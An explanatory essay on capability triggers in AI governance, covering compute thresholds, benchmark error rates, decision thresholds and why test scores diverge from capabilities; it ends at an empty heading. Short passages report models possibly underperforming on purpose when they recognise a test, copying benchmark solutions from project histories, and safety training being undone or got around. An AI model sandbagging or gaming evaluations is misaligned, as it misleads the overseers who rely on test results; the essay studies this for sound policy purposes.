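# Necessary and Sufficient Capability Markers in AI Governance Triggers

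## What a capability trigger is, and what makes a marker necessary or sufficient

A capability trigger is a rule that attaches a duty to a sign that an AI model may be able to do something dangerous. The capability is what the model can do under realistic conditions, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws unaided. The sign, or marker, is something a company or regulator can measure, such as the amount of computation used to train the model or the model's score on a test. The duty may be light (notifying an authority) or heavy (holding back a release until safeguards are ready). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the European Union's AI Act, and leading AI companies' own safety policies all contain capability triggers.

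The laws rely heavily on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100 processor performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy roughly 10,000 such processors for a year.

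A benchmark is a standardised test that researchers use to compare models, such as a set of hard multiple-choice questions or software engineering problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments partly rely on benchmarks and similar tests to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks. It typically describes which capabilities the company tests for, the level at which it will strengthen its safeguards (the capability threshold), and what it will do if the safeguards are not ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which set capability thresholds.

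### Why rules use markers

The simplest rule would name only the dangerous capability. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes that if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if necessary. But it is hard to establish whether a model has X. To test directly whether a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, someone would have to watch it guide an amateur through a harmless task of the same difficulty. Karnofsky calls such tests "limit evals", the hardest evaluations that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, and accepts that they are difficult and costly. Anthropic encountered this difficulty when it supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more about its models' biological capabilities. Anthropic (2026) reported that the results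 remained ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

Many safeguards also have to be in place before anyone knows what the model can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it behaves, may be able to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer therefore has to protect the weights from theft even during the weeks or months of the training run, when there is no finished model to test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) said that no rigorous method existed for determining in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. By contrast, a developer can estimate compute before the run begins from the model's design and the amount of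 training data, which seems to be a large part of its appeal to legislators.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules and acting late may leave society exposed to serious risks. A marker lets a rule operate before better evidence is available, but the rule then depends on how well the marker tracks the capability.

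### The chain from marker to harm, and the step from marker to duty

According to Heim and Koessler, more compute correlates with lower loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors), lower loss with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and they conclude that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. A test score is a more direct measure of capability than compute is. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that capabilities are a better proxy for risk than compute but harder to evaluate, and that direct estimates of risk, though ideal in theory, are still highly unreliable.

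Whether a capability leads to harm depends on much besides the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment would bring a novice with no centrifuges or fissile material hardly any closer to a bomb, but a state with a civilian nuclear industry might get much more out of it.

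In the passages that METR quotes, Google DeepMind and Meta link capabilities to harm in different ways, though neither treats a capability as a guarantee of harm. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm through the main foreseeable paths, which makes those capabilities necessary for those harms. Meta starts from threat scenarios that it considers "potentially sufficient to produce a catastrophic outcome" and asks how far a model would uniquely enable them.

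The step from marker to duty differs from all of these links because people decide it. For example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations triggers a report only because a legislature decided that it should. New experiments could refute the claim that models above some compute level are dangerous, which could make a rule that developers above that level must publish a report look unwise but would not make it false.

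### Necessary and sufficient markers

Let M stand for "the model meets the marker" and C for "the model has the capability".

- M is **sufficient** for C if M implies C. Only models with the capability meet the marker, so meeting it shows that the capability is present.
- M is **necessary** for C if C implies M. Every model with the capability meets the marker. This is the same as saying that no M implies no C, so failing the marker shows that the capability is absent.

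Suppose someone wants to know whether a stranger can fly a plane. Good eyesight, with or without glasses, is necessary, since a person who cannot see the runway cannot land on it. It is not sufficient, because most people with good eyesight cannot fly. A completed solo flight is sufficient, because nobody takes off and lands alone without being able to fly. But it is not necessary, since a student about to make her first solo flight can already fly.

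Swartz (1997) points out in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* that any two conditions must stand in exactly one of four relations. These relations apply to markers as follows.

| Kind of marker | If the model meets it | If the model fails it | The same for flying a plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary only | Capability may be present or absent | Capability is absent | Good eyesight |
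| Sufficient only | Capability is present | Capability may be present or absent | A completed solo flight |
| Both | Capability is present | Capability is absent | Being able to take off and land safely alone |
| Neither | Capability may be present or absent | Capability may be present or absent | Owning a flying jacket |

A marker in the bottom row can still be useful. Pilots presumably own more flying jackets than other people do, so owning one makes it slightly more likely that someone is a pilot. On a strict reading, most real AI markers probably belong in that row, and their value depends on how often they are wrong.

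A set of necessary markers is sometimes, but not always, jointly sufficient. Swartz lists seven conditions that together make a figure a square. He also describes a philosophy textbook that gave five necessary conditions for hearing music from a Walkman and declared them jointly sufficient. His students came up with seven more, including that the listener must not be deaf, and he saw no practical limit to the list. Building a weapon or breaking into a defended network seems closer to the Walkman case, so a model that passes a dozen prerequisite tests may still lack another necessary ability that nobody tested.

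The definitions have to cover models that someone could realistically build, not just those that exist. Otherwise, as long as no model had the capability, every marker would count as necessary for it because there would be no counterexample. This is a version of an oddity in the bare logical "if" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* discusses, and it has had practical consequences. When Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023, no broadly capable model appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so nobody could have checked a proposed compute threshold against a real case.

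The encyclopedia also separates a reason why something is so from a reason for thinking that it is so. In its example, Solange's presence at a seminar means that the seminar is good, either because her contributions make it good or because she only attends seminars that are good already. Compute is a reason of the first kind because it helps produce the capability, while a test score is evidence that the capability exists. The difference matters once developers have a motive to stay under a threshold. Heim and Koessler observe that a developer using given methods generally cannot cut compute without losing capability, but might lower its score on a particular benchmark and keep the capability largely intact.

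### Two errors

One error is to conclude that a model has a capability because it meets a marker that is merely necessary. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. In the flying example, it means concluding that anyone who can read an eye chart can fly a plane. The error would be easy to make in a situation Anthropic describes. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it says these tests alone do not support a strong argument that the risk is high. Any dangerous model would pass them, but many harmless models might pass them too.

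The opposite error is to conclude that a model lacks a capability because it fails a marker that is sufficient but not necessary. Breaking into a realistic test network shows that a model can do so, but a model that fails may have lacked time, the right tools or a good prompt. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds on what a model can do and allows that real-world use may bring out significantly more.

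To rule a capability out, a tester needs a necessary marker, and Karnofsky describes how to make one. The tester first specifies a limit eval, then designs a test that is easier to run and that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass. Poor performance on the easier test is then evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. This inference requires an argument that passing the easier test really is a prerequisite, and it assumes that the model's score reflects its ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives a reason for caution about that assumption, since low benchmark accuracy sometimes comes from incidental failures rather than a real gap in capability. If a capable model can fail the easier test for such a reason, passing it is not a necessary marker.

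### Evidential status and legal status

A marker's evidential status is whether it is necessary or sufficient for the capability, which is a question of fact. Its legal status is whether it is necessary or sufficient for the duty, and that depends on what the rule provides. The same terms apply here to company policies, though these are mostly voluntary. A rule can properly make a marker sufficient for a duty even when the marker is not sufficient for the capability, because the duty is precautionary and worth imposing on some harmless models in order to reach the dangerous ones.

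A larger mismatch is tolerable when the duty is lighter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that, as a general principle, obligations should be commensurate with risk. Heim and Koessler apply a similar idea to markers, pairing cruder proxies with lighter, less definitive requirements and keeping more burdensome requirements for better proxies. They would let a compute threshold trigger notification, testing and a few precautionary safeguards, provided that the developer may drop the safeguards if they prove unnecessary. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks,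 although having that many users doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

AI companies have acted on the same reasoning. Anthropic reports that it applied the relevant safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger safeguards after a security incident and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model "may meet" the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework. Karnofsky extends this reasoning to a model that passes even the hardest practicable test. Such a model could still lack the capability in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to find out, so he thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

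A harmless model above a compute threshold is therefore a false positive for the marker, but that alone is not a good objection to a reporting duty. It would be a much better objection to a ban. It is probably more dangerous to assume that a model below the threshold is safe. The duty doesn't apply to such a model, and its developer may be inclined to present that as a finding of safety. But crossing the threshold can be necessary for the duty without being necessary for the capability, and Heim and Koessler expressly allow that some low-compute models could present significant risks.

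### "And", "or" and "unless"

Few rules rest on one marker, and the way a rule joins its conditions affects whether each is necessary or sufficient. SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The statutory text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as a developer of such models that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. Compute and revenue are therefore each necessary for the duty to publish, but sufficient only together. A developer that crosses the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold has a lighter transparency duty, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

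Two necessary markers joined with "and" still make a necessary marker. If C implies M₁ and C implies M₂, then C implies both, so a rule that requires both misses no dangerous model. High revenue is not a necessary marker, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer is not rich. Even if every dangerous model had used more than 10²⁶ operations, the combined test would miss those from developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The purpose of the revenue condition is to spare smaller firms the heavier burden.

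When a trigger joins its conditions with "or", each condition is sufficient for the duty and none is necessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) considers this structure for deciding which AI systems need an outside audit. It also describes a kind of system that a single threshold on general benchmark scores would miss, one that scores poorly on general tests but has dangerous capabilities in one area, perhaps because of its training data. A second threshold aimed at that area would catch it. A rule that joins markers with "or" is sufficient for the capability if every marker is, but if even one is not, each of that marker's false positives becomes a false positive of the whole rule.

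Under a rebuttable presumption, the duty applies if the model meets the marker, unless the developer shows that the capability is absent. The EU AI Act uses such a presumption for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The marker is enough to start the duty but not always enough to sustain it, and the developer carries the burden of proof. That burden matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was for Anthropic's biology tests. Unclear evidence leaves the duty in force if the developer must disprove the capability, whereas no duty would apply if a regulator had to prove the capability first.

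## How strong a marker has to be: error rates, base rates and costs

A strictly necessary marker never gives a false negative, and a strictly sufficient one never gives a false positive. Most real markers are neither, so it matters how often they produce each kind of error. Doctors have the same problem with blood tests and scans, and the measures they use apply to AI models with little change.

### Measuring a marker's errors

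Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, sets out the standard measures. Applied to models instead of patients, they are:

- Sensitivity: the share of models with the capability that meet the marker.
- Specificity: the share of models without the capability that fail the marker.
- Base rate: the share of all models that have the capability. For a single new model, it is the probability that a well-informed person would give before seeing the result.
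- Likelihood ratio: how many times as common a result is among models with the capability as among models without it. For a pass, this is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). For a fail, it is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

A nearly necessary marker has a sensitivity close to 1, and a nearly sufficient marker has a specificity close to 1. Doctors sometimes use the rule of thumb that a negative result on a sensitive test rules a disease out and a positive result on a specific test rules it in. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) argues that this rule is misleading, because the strength of a result depends on both sensitivity and specificity, as well as the base rate. For example, every dangerous model exceeds a compute threshold of one FLOP, so exceeding it is a strictly necessary marker with perfect sensitivity. But the threshold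 can't rule any model out, because no model falls below it.

### One test at two base rates

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a test for a dangerous capability has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and evaluators give it to 2,000 models.

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the capability that pass | 95 | 950 |
| Models without it that pass | 380 | 200 |
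| Chance of the capability after a pass | 20% | 83% |
| Models with the capability that fail | 5 | 50 |
| Models without it that fail | 1,520 | 800 |
| Chance of the capability after a fail | 0.3% | 6% |

At the 5% base rate, four out of five passes are false positives because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones.

Likelihood ratios give the same answers with less arithmetic. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. A pass on this test has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, which multiplies those odds to 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. A fail has a likelihood ratio of about 0.06. Baeyens and colleagues quote conventional bands in which a ratio between 2 and 5 is weak evidence that a condition is present and a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence that it is absent. The invented test is therefore much better at ruling the capability out than at ruling it in, as expected of a nearly necessary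 marker.

Real tests behave the same way. Habibzadeh gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.93. An 80-year-old man who tests positive has about a 98% chance of having the disease, assuming that 80% of men his age have it. A 25-year-old who tests positive has a less than 5% chance, assuming that 0.5% of men his age have it. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and finds a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for violent reoffending, close to that of the invented test. A defendant with a high-risk score has a 47% chance of reoffending violently if 17.3% of defendants do so, but an 8% chance if 2% do.

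For AI, the base rate rises as developers build more capable models. A pass then goes from probably a false alarm to probably real, and a fail that was once close to conclusive leaves a one in seventeen chance that the model has the capability. A developer that runs last year's test on this year's model therefore can't simply reuse last year's conclusion, even if the score is the same.

The example also holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while models improve, which is probably too generous to the test. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests most often misclassify people whose true condition is close to the cut-off. When a whole population shifts towards the cut-off, more of its healthy members sit just below it, and specificity falls. They cite a review of medical tests in which specificity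 fell by between 0.1% and 0.5% for each percentage point that the disease became more common. If the upper figure held for the invented test from 5% to 50%, specificity would drop to about 0.58, and a pass would mean a 69% chance instead of 83%. There is no particular reason to expect the same figure for AI models, but specificity seems likely to fall for them too, because models that can almost do something dangerous should produce more false positives than models that cannot come close.

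More basically, nobody has good estimates of these quantities for AI. Medical researchers measure a test's sensitivity by comparing it with a "gold standard" test, which by definition makes no errors. The closest equivalent for a dangerous capability is the kind of limit eval Karnofsky describes, and evaluators can't run one on hundreds of models. Suppose they found ten models that definitely had the capability, and all ten passed a cheaper test. That would look like perfect sensitivity, but a test with a true sensitivity of 0.75 would produce the same result about 6% of the time.

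### Combining tests

Developers usually run several tests, so they also need a rule for combining the results. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* calls the two simplest rules "believe the negative" (the combined result is positive only if every test is positive) and "believe the positive" (it is positive if any test is). *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* adds a majority rule. The next table applies all three rules to three copies of the invented test at a base rate of 5%, assuming the tests' errors are independent.

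| Rule for a positive result | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of the capability if positive | Chance if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a single test | 0.95 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.3% |
| Pass all three | 0.857 | 0.992 | 85% | 0.8% |
| Pass at least two | 0.993 | 0.896 | 33% | 0.04% |
| Pass any one | 0.9999 | 0.512 | 10% | 0.001% |

The arithmetic is short. A capable model passes all three tests with probability 0.95³, or 0.857, and a harmless model does so with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. A capable model fails all three with probability 0.05³, about one in 8,000, while a harmless one does so with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. Requiring all three passes thus brings the combination close to a sufficient marker, and accepting any one brings it close to a necessary marker, at the price of flagging nearly half of all harmless models. The majority rule beats the single test on both measures.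 (A formula that merges many benchmark scores into one number is another way of combining them.)

These gains depend heavily on the tests' errors being independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers do not usually report how their tests' errors are related. The assumption looks less safe for AI, where evaluators often run all the tests on one model with the same tools and prompts. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, corrects the formulas for two tests by adding a covariance term, which measures how far the tests tend to err on the same cases. The second test adds less the more often they err together, and nothing if they always do.

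Even a modest overlap in the tests' errors makes the combined result much less reliable. Suppose that 2% of capable models fail all three tests for a shared reason, such as a broken tool in the test environment. The "any one" rule then misses at least one in 50 capable models, instead of one in 8,000. Or suppose that 5% of harmless models pass all three because the answers leaked into their training data. At a base rate of 5%, a model that passes all three then has less than a 50% chance of having the capability, instead of 85%. Evaluators would do better to choose tests that fail for different reasons, such as a written exam and a hands-on task, than to add more tests of the same type.

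Testers can also work in stages. In HIV testing, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes, a highly sensitive test comes first, and only people who test positive take a highly specific one, which can therefore be slower and more expensive. Koessler and colleagues' proposal to use compute as a first filter for capability tests works the same way. Staging saves money, but it is still a version of the "pass all" rule, so a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold never gets the capability tests.

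### When to act

What a developer should do depends on both the probability that the model has the capability and the losses from the two possible mistakes, which may be very different. Let p be that probability. Let L be the net loss from missing a real capability, which is the harm that safeguards would have prevented minus the burden they would have imposed. Let K be the burden of needless safeguards, including money, delay and refusals to legitimate users.

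If the developer adds safeguards, the expected cost of doing so needlessly is (1 − p)K. If it does not, the expected loss is pL. Acting is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)K, which rearranges to:

p > K / (K + L)

If L is twenty times K, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The developer should then act even when the capability is probably absent, as long as its probability is above that threshold. Companies that strengthen safeguards because they "cannot rule out" a capability may be following a rough version of this rule.

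Doctors have used the same reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, write the threshold probability of disease as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, treatment is worth giving at any probability above 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. To test whether doctors behave this way, Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of lung clots and leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm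 fell.

When L is twenty times K, the threshold is 4.8%. At a base rate of 5%, an untested model is already just above it, so the developer should have the safeguards in place by default and use the invented test to find out whether it can remove them. A fail lowers the probability to 0.3%, which is low enough to do so. At a base rate of 50%, a fail leaves the probability at 6%, so the developer should keep the safeguards whatever the result and has no reason to run the test for this purpose. The result can change the decision only when the base rate is between about 1% and 44%. Above that range, the developer needs better evidence to remove the safeguards. If the model failed at least two of three independent tests, for example, the probability would fall from 50% to 0.8%, which is low enough.

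The ratio of L to K also affects where to set a threshold. As Habibzadeh explains, raising a test's cut-off makes the test more specific and less sensitive. The larger L is relative to K, the lower the cut-off should be. Heavier duties raise K and so require more certainty, which fits the principle that crude markers should trigger only light duties. But a light duty also prevents less harm, so L shrinks as well. For example, notifying an authority prevents harm only if the authority acts on the information.

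### If nobody knows the costs

One objection is that nobody can quantify L and K. A company and its critics might disagree about the ratio of L to K by a factor of a thousand, and the formula would then make each side's existing view look more precise than it is.

Levy and Perl (2026) find in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major AI regulatory framework defines acceptable risk quantitatively. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance numerically. That company's framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probabilities to specific risks.

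Still, applying the rule requires only the ratio of L to K, and a rough estimate is often enough. At a base rate of 5%, a pass on the invented test justifies safeguards if L is more than 4 times K, and a fail justifies removing them unless L is more than 304 times K. People who put the ratio at 5 and at 300 would therefore make the same decision after either result. At a base rate of 50%, they would disagree after a fail, because safeguards would then be justified if L were more than 16 times K. Disputes about costs therefore seem likely to matter more as models get closer to the capability. A company that declines to estimate the ratio still acts as if it had chosen one. If it waits until a capability is more likely than not before adding safeguards, it is treating L and K as equal.

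The objection is much stronger for the most extreme harms. If L is a million times K, the threshold is about one in a million. With a base rate of 5%, even a model that failed all three independent tests would have about a 13 in a million chance of having the capability, so it would still need safeguards. No realistic amount of testing could change that, and the dispute would be over the base rate and how likely the capability is to lead to the harm.

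Who does the estimating also matters, because the developer bears much of K while the public bears most of L. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to produce artificially low risk estimates, and they think regulators have more legitimacy to decide what risk is acceptable. Levy and Perl would separate the two jobs. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure, as an open value judgement, and engineers would then check whether a system meets it. This separation seems useful even though their checking method would not work for most dangerous capabilities. The method measures errors under random changes to a system's inputs, and Levy and Perl do not claim that it covers malicious attacks.

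Koessler and colleagues report that, for an accident that kills 1,000 people, regulators in other industries have set acceptable annual probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times less likely. That amounts to making L grow faster than the death toll.

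For AI, they recommend using estimates of acceptable risk mainly to help set capability thresholds in advance, then relying on those thresholds to make decisions. The argument about L and K then happens before the release decision, when a company has less reason to find the risk acceptable. In 2024 they found that companies setting these thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so, which can make thresholds too strict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes much the same criticism and adds that the thresholds often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making risk thresholds specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict.

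### Why fix a rule that will sometimes be wrong

Careful case-by-case judgment does not always do better than a threshold set in advance, even though the threshold will be wrong about some models. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). On his account, a legal rule is a generalisation that officials follow even in cases where it does not serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it also stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive.

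Over-inclusion corresponds roughly to false positives, and under-inclusion to false negatives. But Schauer judges a rule against its purpose, which for an AI trigger is to prevent harm. So a marker that tracked a capability perfectly would still be over-inclusive if it flagged a model that had the capability but could not realistically lead to harm.

Schauer accepts that following rules produces some unjust or silly results. He replies that officials who are free to depart from a rule also make mistakes, so we should compare the expected harm from the rule's errors with the expected harm from theirs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a panel of experts with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 could replace the test above. Across 2,000 models at a base rate of 5%, the test makes 385 errors and the panel makes 115, but the panel misses 20 dangerous models and the test misses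 5. With L at twenty times K, the panel's errors add up to 495K and the test's to 480K. At a base rate of 50%, both make 250 errors, but the panel's total is more than three times the test's. A panel with 0.90 on both measures would beat the test at the lower base rate, though not at the higher one. Schauer also says that the comparison will not always favour rules. It probably favours them more when the developer exercises the judgement, because it has a commercial interest in finding its model safe.

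He also observes that people treat the two kinds of misfit differently. If a restaurant has a "No dogs" rule, letting in a guide dog seems a modest exception, but using the rule to turn away a bear or a pig seems a bolder claim of authority. A rebuttable presumption, like the one in the EU AI Act, allows only the modest kind of correction. When L is much larger than K, false negatives are the more harmful errors, and a trigger that lets developers argue their way out but lets nobody add a dangerous model below the threshold corrects only false positives.

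## Why test scores and capabilities come apart

Tests of AI models produce both false negatives and false positives, mostly for different reasons. A capable model can fail because the tester gave it poor tools, too little computation or a faulty question. A model without the capability can pass because the answers were in its training data, or because the test was much easier than the real activity.

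### Low scores from capable models

Elicitation is the work a tester does to bring out a model's best performance. It includes writing good prompts, giving the model enough attempts, training it further on similar tasks (fine-tuning), and building a scaffold, which is software that lets the model plan, use tools and keep track of a long task.

Benchmarks usually limit each attempt to a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) raised these limits for six leading models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, going from 64,000 to 5 million raised them by 11.9 points.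 The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. On a software engineering test and a medical one, higher limits added only 0.3 points.

Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks where the researchers tried it. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 when they did not. These gains need careful interpretation because the researchers credited a model with its best answer even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. Whether this is fair depends on how easily someone doing the task can tell which answer works. Someone breaking into a computer can usually see whether an attempt has worked, but someone following a faulty laboratory protocol might not find out for weeks.

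Newer models generally reached higher scores at large token budgets, and all ten models that attempted a set of hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. A developer that tests every model with the same budget may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

The scaffold can matter even more. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes attempts that a software fault disrupted, and counting those as failures halves it. One scaffold had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but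 among Anthropic's models the most capable one gained the most on the harder questions. Starace also cites an earlier result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a coding benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

Users may also build better scaffolds after a model's release, which testers cannot try beforehand. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, recommend watching public leaderboards for new techniques, but concede that some people will keep their improvements secret. One company, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, commits to matching its elicitation to the resources of the people who might misuse each capability. That seems like the right standard, but it is demanding if those people work for a government.

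Refusals cause another kind of false negative. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on biological knowledge, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave deliberately limited answers 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) attributes GPT-5.2-Thinking's lower score to these responses. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts such responses as successes. This overstates the model's knowledge, since the model would have got some of those questions wrong. But a refusal is no evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and someone who gets around the safety training could obtain the answer. When the aim is to rule out a capability, overstating the score is therefore safer than understating it.

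Some questions are close to impossible even for a perfect model. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and the model has to write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. The review covered only these harder problems, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 faulty problems still make up 16% of it. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

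A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and could even underperform deliberately. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

### High scores from models without the capability

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers enter a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its problems come from public code that many AI developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording. In one case, Google's model needed only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered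 almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them used the project's release notes to supply a detail missing from the description. On a faulty problem, a model could therefore pass by remembering the original fix while another failed despite writing a sound one.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the faults inflated scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already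 dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Removing the benchmark from the training data would not have prevented this, since the models could find the answers while taking it.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

Even a test with sound questions and secret answers may measure something other than the capability it is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about that capability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not show that a model can handle large numbers.

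Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The review covers academic work up to 2024 and not companies' private tests for dangerous capabilities, which could be better or worse.

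Psychologists have a standard way to check construct validity, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to AI. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a hacking test correlated as closely with scores on general knowledge tests as with scores on other hacking tests, it would be hard to claim that the test measured hacking in particular.

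Tests of dangerous capabilities also tend to leave out opponents and the messiness of real conditions. OpenAI acknowledges that its simulated networks have no active defenders and fewer distractions than real ones. Partly for this reason, it calls excelling on all three of its cybersecurity tests "necessary but not sufficient" for its High threshold. METR has seen a similar gap between test performance and ordinary work. AI agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine.

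### One success or many

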